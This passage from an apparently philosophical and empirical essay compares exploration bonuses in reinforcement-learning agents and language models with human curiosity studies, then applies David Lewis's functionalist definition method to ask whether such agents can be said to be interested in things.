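where the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual observation. Suppose that the world model's error on some event was 100 before the latest update and is now 80. The bonus is ln(100/80) ≈ 0.22. If the event is random static, the error was about 100 before and is still about 100, so the bonus averages roughly zero. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 10 to 8 earns as much as a fall from 100 to 80.

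Hou and colleagues call this bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that it rises whenever information gain does. Their theorem proves something weaker. It shows that

bonus ≥ information gain / c

for a positive constant c, and that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. These facts don't rule out a larger bonus for a smaller information gain.

This can happen even with only two possible world models. In the theorem, when c is 1, the bonus is the log-probability of the data under the better model minus the average log-probability across both models, weighted by the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose the agent starts out undecided, and the data are 4 times as probable under the better model, a difference of 2 bits. The bonus is 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit, and the information gain is about 0.28 bits. Now suppose the agent was already 90% sure of the better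 model, and the data are 4,096 times as probable under it, a difference of 12 bits. The bonus rises to 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 bits, but the information gain falls to about 0.15 bits, because the agent had little left to learn.

The theorem also describes an idealised bonus, which averages over every world model the agent considers possible, whereas the actual error model learns from the recent errors of a single network. The idealised bonus cannot be negative, but the real one is negative whenever the new error is larger than expected. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

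In a test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to the same image again, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. The method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* took about 400 steps to reach that point. Until then, its bonus differed between the two, which could draw an agent to the random digits.

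The researchers then measured exploration in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall displayed random static, and in another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents with the learning-progress bonus visited 1,434 places on average with the static wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any rival method. The paper also says that they did best in the maze without noise, but one of its captions lists a rival as best there. That rival rewards observations far from anything seen earlier in the episode. Agents using the rival method visited 1,276 places, and the paper's overall average implies about 1,269 for learning progress. The advantage of the learning-progress bonus is therefore limited to mazes with noise.

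A task with a car in a valley shows this more clearly. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
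| Error in predicting a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise almost entirely stopped agents with the prediction-error bonus from exploring, as one would expect from the formulas. It reduced exploration much less in agents rewarded for disagreement between world models, which approximates expected information gain. These agents did worse than those rewarded for learning progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only five runs per method and the results for learning progress varied widely.

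In Atari games, the bonus for learning progress came first in four of six comparisons. In versions where an idle action replaced the screen with a random photograph, the score with this bonus fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in the ordinary version of Space Invaders lost its entire score in the altered one.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress bonus declined as the agent ran out of things to learn nearby, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new part of the game. This fits the first part of the fading role well, because the decline depends on improving predictions and needs no separate rule. It is weaker evidence for the second part, in which mastering one thing makes related things more attractive. The bonus rose because the agent reached somewhere new, and the experiment doesn't show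 that its earlier learning led it there.

Designers can also make a bonus fade by reducing its weight on a fixed schedule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary algorithms to search for good schedules for three bonuses, which rewarded causing any change, visiting rarely seen states and getting close to the goal. The schedules consistently gave novelty the most weight early in training. On a task with a locked door, the best schedule raised the average return from 0.668 to 0.744. On a harder task, the best schedule reached 0.902, against 0.871 for the task reward alone, but schedules from two of the four algorithms led to complete failure in seven out of ten runs. A schedule depends on how long training has lasted, so it would reduce the weight of the bonus even for an agent that had mastered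 nothing. Fading produced by such a schedule doesn't match how interest fades in people.

### Persistence

Agents in many of these experiments kept exploring for millions of steps without any task reward, so a bonus can sustain activity, but it is less clear whether it can keep an agent working on one difficult task. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, an agent must save two keys and forgo the immediate reward for opening other doors. Burda and colleagues report that their agents rarely did this because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward. They conclude that the bonus handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans whose benefits come much later.

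How an algorithm adds up future bonuses also affects how much an agent explores. If the total stops when the game ends, an agent that attempts a dangerous jump risks losing every later bonus. When Burda and colleagues let the total continue into the next game, agents that received only the bonus explored more rooms. Both versions used the same rule to calculate the bonus for each image, so the difference came from how the agent valued future bonuses.

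In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues described another failure, called detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, then happens to wander into the right one and follows the bonuses there. By the time it finishes, it has used up the bonuses in the first half of the left corridor, and its policy may no longer lead it that way. The unexplored half still offers a bonus, but the agent gets no reward for walking back to it. People also get distracted, but someone who stops partway through a novel can usually find their place again.

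Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. It averaged over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about five times as many as the random-network agents. It added no exploration bonus to the reward, so its success came from the archive. In its exploration phase, it could restore saved positions in the game instead of having to play its way back to them.

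Never Give Up, a method that Badia and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the bonus but renews it with each new game. The agent remembers what it has seen in the current game and receives a bonus for anything that differs. This memory empties when a new game starts, so the route to an unfinished area earns a bonus again. The method multiplies this bonus by a number between 1 and 5, which is higher for things that are new over the agent's whole lifetime. Its agents averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where the random-network agents had scored −3. When Hou and colleagues rebuilt the method for Montezuma's Revenge, their agent earned nothing in 50 million steps, but they stopped early because training takes days.

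Never Give Up keeps the agent exploring, but its bonus for familiar places never fades for good. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, a room that the agent has fully mastered becomes worth exploring again in each new game. A person who knows a museum by heart may enjoy going back, but is unlikely to search every room as if for the first time.

Kayal and colleagues summarise two comparisons of episodic bonuses, which reset at the start of each episode, and lifetime bonuses, which build up across episodes. In randomly generated mazes, episodic bonuses mattered more. A later study found that episodic bonuses work better when episodes have little in common, and lifetime bonuses work better when they share a lot. This makes sense because an agent can only apply what it learned in one maze to the next if the mazes are alike. But neither kind of bonus measures whether the agent is stuck on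 something worth solving. The experiments are much better evidence that bonuses sustain exploration in general than that they sustain work on a hard problem.

### Attention

In 2018, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues built an agent that could turn, move around a simulated room and push objects. One of its networks learned how the room works, and another learned to predict where the first would make mistakes. The agent chose actions it expected to cause these mistakes, and learned to keep objects in view and gather them together. The bonus caused this attention to objects, because the agent had no other reason to look at them. But the agent directs its attention by moving, so its behavior is also a case of approach.

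When people pay attention, they also process one part of a scene more thoroughly than the rest. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module selects part of its input, but experiments by Burda and colleagues suggest that this selection matters less than one might expect. Agents beat random play in 75% of Atari games with the module's learned features and in 70% with features from a random network. In a direct comparison, the learned features did better in only 55% of games.

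Burda and colleagues trained agents on one level of Super Mario Bros. and moved them to another. Random and learned features both helped when the two levels took place by day, but only learned features helped when the second took place at night. This may be because the learned features filter out irrelevant detail such as the colour of the sky. That filter doesn't depend on the bonus, so it is a separate component.

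Some designs use attention to compute the bonus. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba mentions one based on self-attention, a technique that lets a network weight parts of its input differently. The bonus for a state fades as the agent masters it. To fill the role that interest plays in people, the bonus would also have to influence how the network weights its input.

Training on a bonus could have this effect indirectly. An agent that learns from images adjusts its visual processing along with its choice of actions, so a bonus for approaching skulls might make its network more sensitive to skulls. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Researchers could test it by training agents with and without a bonus, showing both the same images, and measuring how much each network's output changes when the objects that earned the bonus are blurred. The evidence so far supports an effect of bonuses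 on where agents look, but not on how thoroughly they process what they see.

### Memory

Many agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced prioritized replay, which trains an agent more often on experiences where its estimate of future reward was badly wrong. This method beat ordinary replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. It responds only to surprises about reward, so an agent that met a strange new creature with no bearing on its score would not replay the encounter more often.

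Curious Replay (Kauvar et al., 2023) comes closer to interest. It replays experiences more often if the world model has rarely trained on them or predicts them badly, whether or not they involve reward. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and build tools, it raised an agent's average score from 14.5 to 19.4.

Both methods let an agent learn more from an experience it has had only once, but neither needs an exploration bonus. The agents learned from ordinary task rewards, so setting β to zero would clearly leave the replay rule favouring the same kinds of experience. The agent as a whole may fill the memory role, but through the added replay rule rather than a bonus.

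Designers could use a single error signal both to calculate the bonus and to choose what to replay. One state would then affect both what the agent approaches and what it remembers, as interest seems to do in people. Setting β to zero would remove the effect on approach but leave the effect on memory, so the error signal would be a better candidate for the agent's interest than the bonus.

Errors are a risky guide to what is worth remembering, because a rule that favours large errors will keep replaying random static. This is the noisy-TV problem inside the agent's memory. Curious Replay limits it by giving less priority to experiences it has already replayed many times. People don't seem to have this weakness, since Sobczak and colleagues found no overall effect of surprise on recall. Learning progress might be a better guide, but Learning Progress Monitoring doesn't use it to choose what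 to remember. It stores every experience, and its separate queue keeps only about the last hundred errors, regardless of how interesting they were.

Game scores are also only indirect evidence about memory. An experiment closer to the trivia experiments would show an agent several things once each, vary the size of the bonus each one earns, and later test how well the agent's world model predicts them.

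### Language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training large language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the state as the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or part of a word), and the new state as the old text with that token added. This step is deterministic, so a model that is only writing has no outside world to be surprised by. Designers therefore tend to base bonuses on the model's uncertainty about its own output, or on how predictable its internal activity is.

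Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a model two bonuses based on its own uncertainty. One is larger when the model gave a low probability to the answer it wrote. The other is larger when there is more disagreement among several estimates of how well the answer will do. Together, the bonuses improved results on a mathematics competition by about three percentage points. The disagreement bonus should shrink as the estimators are trained on the same data, as disagreement between world models does. The bonus for improbable answers resembles surprise, except that the model itself produces the improbable event.

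*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the older idea of prediction error to a model that keeps training while it works on a single open problem. The model writes programs, an evaluator scores the results, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. A separate network predicts how the model's internal state will change after each token. When the model chooses a token other than the most probable one, it receives a bonus that depends on the prediction error.

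The control was the same system with the bonus weight set to zero. The bonus improved average results over three runs on five of six mathematical problems. It made no visible difference on the sixth, where results were already close to the best known solution. The largest gain was on a problem about Hadamard matrices, where the largest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, where lower is better, the score fell only from 0.380918 to 0.380880.

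These comparisons are slightly biased towards the bonus, because Feng and colleagues chose its weight separately for most problems, using results on the same problems. They also didn't report how much the runs varied. The largest weight they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks. Still, the gains appeared with models of three sizes, so the bonus probably helps.

The bonus probably helps by making the model try more varied programs, which is a form of approach. Programs differed more from one another with the bonus, but the measure compared only their length, number of lines and characters. Two programs could differ in all three and still use the same idea.

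CURIO does little to fill the other roles. Feng and colleagues credit each bonus only to the token that earned it, so the bonus doesn't reward the earlier steps that led to a discovery. They also rescale the prediction errors after every round of training, so if all the errors halved, the bonuses would stay about the same size. The bonus for a particular kind of step can still shrink relative to others, but the overall decline comes from a preset schedule, which halves the bonuses' weight by the middle of training.

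Some of the errors may also be impossible to eliminate, because the separate network receives only the model's latest internal state, while the model's next state depends on the whole text. CURIO could therefore reward steps that the separate network has too little information to predict.

Language models can also learn new things without a bonus. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. In the hardest category, the model must use the result of one search to choose the next, for example by finding out who directed a film before looking up that person's nationality. The researchers gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions and counted the questions it answered correctly at least once.

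Before this training, the model could answer 77 of the questions. After training with a reward only for correct answers, it could answer 81 (five gained, one lost). Another version also received a bonus of 0.1 for finding a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had found. It could answer 78 (four gained, three lost).

This shows that the model didn't need a novelty bonus to answer new questions, but it doesn't show that the bonus did harm. A computing problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The run without a bonus had also reached only 78 questions by step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole difference. The bonus may also have had little variety to add, since the original model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches in its 64 attempts at each question, and training without the bonus raised this to about 45.

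## Studies that compare people and bonus models on the same tasks

Researchers can't give a person an exploration bonus, but they can calculate what each kind of bonus would have paid and test which one best predicts what the person does. They let people explore freely, and for every choice they work out the bonus that each option offered, given what the person had seen so far. A formula called softmax turns these bonuses into probabilities:

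p(i) = exp(w·bᵢ) / Σₖ exp(w·bₖ)

where bᵢ is the bonus for option i, w is how strongly the person responds to the bonus, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose that someone is choosing between four activities, and that the learning-progress bonus is 0.4 for one of them and 0 for the rest. If w is 5, the model gives the first activity a probability of 71% and each of the others about 10%. If w is 0, every activity gets 25%, and if w is negative, the person avoids progress.

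Researchers choose the weight w that makes the person's choices most probable, then do the same for rival bonuses. A model with more weights can fit better by chance, so they either penalise each extra weight or test the model on data they did not use for fitting.

### Progress and difficulty

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) used this method to study how people divide their time between things they might learn. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game about four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food they liked. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one determined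 the food, and in the third, both did. In the fourth, the right answer was random.

Everyone played each family 15 times and then had 250 free choices. Ten and colleagues told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test, and told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. Everyone earned one dollar, however well they guessed. Players who expected a test spent 36.9% of their free choices on the random family, more than on any other. Players without a goal spent only 23.4% there and preferred the easiest family (33.0%). Even so, 52 of these 186 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

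The researchers modeled these choices using competence, learning progress, both or neither. Competence was the share of correct guesses among a player's last 15 with a family. Learning progress was the difference between the share correct in the first ten of those 15 guesses and the share correct in the last nine. They compared the models by AIC, a score that is lower for models that fit better and includes a penalty for each weight. Random choice scored 693, and the model with both measures averaged 492, which is equivalent to giving the family a player chose a typical probability of about 38% instead of 25%. The model with both measures had the lowest AIC for 71% of the players preparing for a test and 74% of the others.

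Progress helps to predict what people choose, but these results don't show that people generally seek it. Ten and colleagues rescaled each player's weights to lie between −1 and 1, and the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other. The standard deviation was about 0.64, so many players must have had negative weights. Some players therefore moved towards progress and others away from it, whereas a learning-progress bonus always rewards it.

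Players whose choices depended mainly on seeking progress learned more. About 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought families they were bad at. They were also less inclined to choose the random family over the hardest learnable one, as the theory predicts. But the researchers grouped players by their choices, so the causation could be reversed. Someone who sticks with a hard family for any reason will probably make progress there, and the model will then classify them as seeking progress.

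The progress measure is more affected by noise than the idealised bonus, which is zero for a fair coin. Ten and colleagues used the absolute change in score, following earlier work on agents that return to a skill when their score on it falls. With pure guessing, luck alone makes this measure about 0.14 on average, while it is 0 for a family that a player always gets right. An agent that maximised it would therefore choose the random family over one it had mastered.

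### Leaving one thing and choosing the next

Losing interest in one thing and becoming interested in another may have different causes. Poli, Meyer and colleagues studied the two separately in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022). They had 55 students play an online game in which three characters hid behind a long hedge. The students chose a character and clicked where they thought it would reappear. One character's positions were scattered but rarely shifted to a new part of the hedge. Another's were close together but shifted often, and the third was in between. The students could change character at any time and received no reward for good guesses.

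The researchers fitted a learning model to each student's guesses. It estimates where a character tends to hide, and puts more weight on the latest position if the character seems to have moved. From this model they calculated

progress = previous error − current error

and

expected progress = current error − error expected next time

They compared progress with novelty, which declines each time a student plays with a character, and with random switching, which becomes more likely the longer a student has stayed.

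Students were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. Each extra standard deviation of progress multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.88, while novelty had no significant effect (p = 0.09). When they chose the next character, novelty had a larger effect than expected progress, multiplying the odds of choosing a character by 2.39 compared with 1.27, though its influence declined as the game went on. The students' errors shrank for two of the characters but not for the noisy one, which they liked least.

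A 12% effect on the odds of leaving is small, and some of it could come from students going back to a character after an unusually bad guess. The formula can give high expected progress after such a guess even when there is nothing to learn. For example, if guesses about a noisy character miss by 5 centimetres on average and the last one missed by 9, expected progress is 4 centimetres, although the next guess will probably be better only because the last one was unlucky.

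Four-year-olds choose in a similar way. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 87 children played the same game on a touchscreen. When they changed characters, they preferred ones that were newer to them (p < 0.001) or offered more expected progress (p = 0.04). The expected size of their errors made no significant difference. Progress with a character predicted staying with it only among children who were getting better at the game. Children who were doing badly were more likely to leave a character just after making progress with it, and tended to stay with familiar ones. The researchers suggest that familiar characters may attract these children by giving them a sense of control.

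Poli and colleagues' paper on adults describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose among 64 games and rated how much they were improving. These ratings did not predict which game they chose next. Participants moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games. Poli and colleagues point out that people may be poor judges of their own progress, which is a good reason to calculate it from their performance instead.

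Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that people also respond to progress that has not yet changed their results. In their game, players choose a potion and try to discover its recipe. A simple potion needs two of four ingredients in the right order, so there are 12 possible recipes. A player who has ruled out six of them has failed every time, so their score has not improved. But their next guess is twice as likely to be right as their first, and they have gained one bit of information. This latent progress is close to information gain, and it could explain why someone keeps working on a problem before their results improve.

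### Novelty in a random region

The strongest evidence against information gain comes from Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They analysed how 57 people explored a network of 61 pictures. Each picture had three discs below it, and clicking a disc led to another picture. Six pictures formed a path towards a goal, and two were traps that made people start again. One disc below the fourth picture on the path led to a region of 50 pictures. In that region, two of the three discs led to another of the 50 pictures at random, and the third always led back to the path.

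The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers arranged the network so that each person would almost certainly find the same goal every time. Participants therefore had a good reason to keep looking for a better goal if theirs was worth 2 francs, but not if it was worth 4.

People in the 2-franc group explored most and spent the most time in the random region. They showed no sign of losing interest in it, as their searches were about as long in the last round as in the second, and the data favoured no change by 3.7 to 1. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they could not earn more there. Poor memory for the route was probably not the reason, because 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

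Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models that differed only in their bonus. Three rewarded novelty, surprise and information gain, respectively. The fourth had no bonus but started with optimistic estimates of the value of untried actions. The novelty bonus for a picture is −log p, where p is the share of all visits that went to that picture. The surprise bonus is also −log p, but p is the probability of reaching the picture from the previous one with the chosen disc.

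Suppose a person has spent half their time on the 50 pictures in the random region and half on the other eight, dividing it evenly within each group. Each picture in the random region then has 1% of the visits and a novelty bonus of about 6.6 bits, while each of the others has 6.25% of the visits and a bonus of 4 bits. The surprise bonus is about 5.6 bits for a random jump and 0 for a predictable move. Once the person knows how the network works, neither kind of move gives them any information, so information gain is the only one of the three bonuses that predicts people will lose interest in the region.

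The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model predicted people's choices best, overall and in each of the three reward groups, and the information gain model came second. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of choices correctly in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also simulated choices from each model and confirmed that their method could identify which model had produced them.

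The result is good evidence that novelty describes this behaviour better than the two rival bonuses do, but weaker evidence that people find novelty interesting in itself, because most participants were looking for money. The 2-franc group knew that better goals existed, and for all they knew, one was hidden among the random pictures.

### Adults, children and agents in an open world

All these tasks offer few kinds of action. Crafter, the survival game from the Curious Replay experiments, offers many more, and Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used it in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to achieve. They also trained agents on two exploration bonuses, one for reaching the boundary of familiar territory and one for visiting varied states. They trained other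 agents on a reward for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe.

Instead of predicting individual choices, Lidayan and colleagues calculated how much of three quantities each player accumulated, and correlated the totals with how many achievements the player unlocked:

- Entropy measures how varied the visited states are.
- Information gain is based on how often the player has tried each action in each state. The first try adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the eleventh only ln(12/11) ≈ 0.09.
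- Empowerment measures how much control the player's actions give them over what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, it is 2 bits. If the result is random whatever the player does, it is 0.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not consistently related to success. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggest that variety matters more early in exploration and control more later.

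These correlations are weak evidence about what motivated the players. Lidayan and colleagues defined a state partly by what the player was carrying, so a player who collects wood and makes a pickaxe reaches new states by doing so. Entropy would therefore rise with achievements even if the player didn't care about variety. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of information gain has the opposite problem, because players can raise it by trying useless actions everywhere. It counts attempts, not changes in belief, so its poor results are not much evidence against information gain as defined earlier.

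Adults beat both kinds of bonus-driven agents on every measure of exploration, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach a similar level. Some of this gap reflects experience, since 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, a similar game. By the researchers' measure, the agents rewarded for visiting varied states visited less varied states than the other trained agents. An agent trained on a formula that describes what people seek won't necessarily behave like them.

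### Why the results differ

None of these researchers tested all the main candidates:

| Study | Learning progress | Information gain | Surprise or error | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and colleagues | Improved predictions | Not tested | Error rate improved predictions | Tested only in an extra analysis |
| Poli and colleagues, adults | Predicted staying and the next choice | Not tested | Not tested | Predicted the next choice |
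| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Not tested | Second best | Worse than novelty | Best |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Not tested | No consistent relation to success | Not tested | Entropy correlated with success |

Some of the apparent conflict therefore arises because the researchers compared different things. The study that used a network of pictures did not test learning progress, so it did not show that novelty explains exploration better. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main models because it depends only on a player's past choices, so using it to explain choices would be circular. When they added familiarity in a separate analysis, progress and competence still helped explain choices.

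The tasks also provided different signals. Players who guess a monster's food or a character's hiding place learn immediately how well they did, so they can notice themselves improving. In the network of pictures, people couldn't measure their success until they reached a goal, but they could easily see whether a picture was new. People may well use whichever signal a task makes easy to follow. The children's and adults' results in the hiding game fit this idea. Novelty guided what they chose to try next, while progress, which people can notice only once they are playing, affected whether they stayed.

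The noise also differed in form, since the noisy character looked the same every time while the random region kept producing pictures that people had rarely seen. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that using the random region was more like changing channels than watching static. Newness can attract people on its own, at least when they are young. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* separates how new an option looks from how uncertain people are about it, and reports that newness alone influences the choices of four- to six-year-olds.

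Goals seem to matter too. People spent extra time on noise mainly when they had reason to think it hid something. The players who overused the random monsters were trying to learn about all four families, a goal that suggests there was something to learn about each, and the people who searched the random region longest knew that better prizes existed. Players without such goals showed no preference for the random monsters, and students in the hiding game disliked the noisy character. The exceptions are the people who went back to the random region after finding the 4-franc goal.

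Noise can attract people, but they don't seem to get stuck on it as agents with surprise bonuses do. Someone who keeps studying a random family of monsters may believe that it follows a rule they haven't found yet. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants which activities are random. If the attraction comes from that belief, it should disappear in that half, whereas a novelty bonus would still reward every new picture.

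### From a good fit to a shared mechanism

The bonus that best predicts people's choices may still be the wrong explanation, since the right one may not be among those compared. The predictions in these experiments are also far from perfect. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their novelty-bonus model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a way of summarising data, and say they "cannot confidently claim" that it reflects how people think.

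Even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would not establish how the bonus affects those choices. In the models of Ten and colleagues, competence and progress directly affect each choice, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to collect bonuses many times before training changes its policy. A person could also choose activities with high progress because they want to be good at something. Progress would then be evidence that they are succeeding and not a reward in itself, but the model would fit their choices equally well.

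How similar an agent and a person look also depends on which behaviour researchers compare. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five language models and 175 people played the potion game. The models received no exploration bonus during the game, so the experiment doesn't test bonuses, but it shows that a score can be misleading. While players could choose their own potions, GPT-5 brewed the right recipe 87% of the time, compared with 40% for people. In a surprise test on all the potions, GPT-5 scored 22% and people scored 64%. GPT-5 had mostly found one easy recipe and repeated it, choosing the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The conclusions were the same for the later GPT-5.4, which played the version of the game made for people.

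Gemini 2.5 Pro looked much more human. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and scored 99% on the test. But many people worked through possible recipes in order, and Gemini rarely did, a difference that measuring only repetition and difficulty would have missed. People also kept going back to recipes they had already solved, often working through all six potions in turn, although they didn't know that a test was coming. A bonus that fades to zero with mastery would not produce this rehearsal by itself.

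Above all, these experiments test only part of the role of interest. The bonuses predict which things people approach and when they leave them, so the results are relevant to approach, a mild kind of persistence, and the fading of interest. None of the researchers measured whether people processed an activity more thoroughly when its bonus was high. The players in Ten and colleagues' experiment reported more interest in the families they had spent more time on, which suggests that their choices were related to interest. But they gave these ratings at the end, and may have inferred their interest from how they had spent their time.

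Some of the experiments recorded what people remembered, but the results don't connect memory to the bonus. Participants who remembered how a random picture was linked to the path had visited that picture more often than those who didn't. Players who sought progress mastered more families of monsters, but they also divided their practice differently. Both results could come from exposure alone, unlike people's better memory for interesting trivia answers.

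A better test would check whether a single measure fits several of the roles that interest plays. Researchers could show a different unrelated object on each turn of the hiding game, track players' eyes, and later test their memory for the objects and for where the characters had appeared. If learning progress does what interest does, it should predict whether players stay, what they look at closely, and which positions they remember. If it predicts only whether they stay, then it matches people's choices but not the state that produces them.

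## The argument that a coarse description of the role is enough

According to coarse-grained functionalism, interest is whatever state plays a certain broadly described role. If so, an agent could be interested in something without sharing the mechanisms behind human interest. The view's best-known method comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used everyday knowledge about a mental state to define it.

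### From platitudes to a definition

Lewis (1972) begins *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a detective explaining a murder to the guests at a country house. In the story, X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, Y set a bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests learn what the three names mean only from the story. If they find out that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that these three are X, Y and Z. The detective could have begun with "There are three people such that" instead of using the names, and explained the murder just as well.

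Lewis treats the names of mental states in the same way. We collect the platitudes about them, which are claims about their causes and effects that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. We then join the platitudes into one sentence and replace the name of each mental state with a variable. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example, in which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce wincing, anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to end.

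Analytic functionalism is the view that platitudes like these give the meanings of our words for mental states. Psychofunctionalism relies instead on the findings of scientific psychology. The platitudes don't specify what the state is made of. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis thinks that neural activity plays these roles in people, but allows that charges on a silicon chip could play them elsewhere, and that artificial intelligences might one day have such states.

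### A sentence for interest

The five roles make a reasonable set of platitudes about interest. Most teachers would accept them without reading any experiments. With the name removed, they become the following definition. A system is interested in a thing if it is in some state x towards that thing, and x tends to

1. make the system attend to the thing rather than to its surroundings,
2. make it approach the thing,
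3. keep it at the thing when nothing else rewards it for staying,
4. make it remember the thing better than other things it has met as often, and
5. fade as the system masters the thing.

In symbols, where s is the system, t is the thing and each capital letter stands for one clause:

interested(s, t) ⇔ ∃x [x is a state of s towards t ∧ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ K(x) ∧ M(x) ∧ F(x)]

The same x appears in every clause, so five unrelated mechanisms that each did one of these jobs would not satisfy the definition. The definition covers only momentary interest. Individual interest can grow with mastery, so it would need a separate variable.

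To test a learning-progress agent, we need a candidate for x. The bonus alone is a poor one, because it is a number that arrives after each observation and then disappears. A better candidate is the agent's state when its predictions about a thing have been improving and its policy favours the thing as a result. Lewis allows for broad states like this. He imagines two calculators that store a carried digit in different places, depending on how someone has set a switch. He argues that the same state plays the role in both machines if we describe it as a state of a part large enough to include the switch.

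The agent satisfies the approach clause, and it satisfies the fading clause once its behaviour has adjusted to its shrinking bonus. It only partly satisfies the persistence clause, since it may give up when stuck, and the attention clause, since it may look towards a thing without processing it more thoroughly. It fails the memory clause because any replay rule that improves its memory is separate from x.

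### Imperfect fit

Read strictly, the definition excludes the learning-progress agent, but Lewis allows for imperfect fit. Suppose the detective said that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. The story as told is true of nobody, yet the guests would still know who Y was. Lewis therefore gives each name to whatever fits the story best, provided that one candidate fits best and fits well enough. For mental states, he suggests requiring most of the platitudes, not all. If "most" means three out of five, a state qualifies by satisfying any three clauses.

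Lewis later wrote that a state may fit its name imperfectly but still well enough to deserve it, and that our use of words doesn't settle how close the fit must be. Chemists once called a gas "dephlogisticated air" because of a mistaken theory of burning. Lewis thinks there is no fact about whether they were referring to oxygen or to nothing.

Scoring some candidates shows how much this leaves open. In the table, a candidate scores 1 for satisfying a clause, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing it.

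| Clause | Learning-progress agent | Surprise-bonus agent | Hungry person, towards food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Approach | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading with mastery | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The surprise-bonus agent persists even when it is stuck, but its bonus fades only for things that become predictable. Hunger makes people look at food, seek it out and keep looking for it, but it fades when they eat, not when they understand the food. Hunger may also improve memory for food, which would raise its score. These scores are rough, but it is worrying that an agent stuck watching static and a hungry person both score as well as the learning-progress agent.

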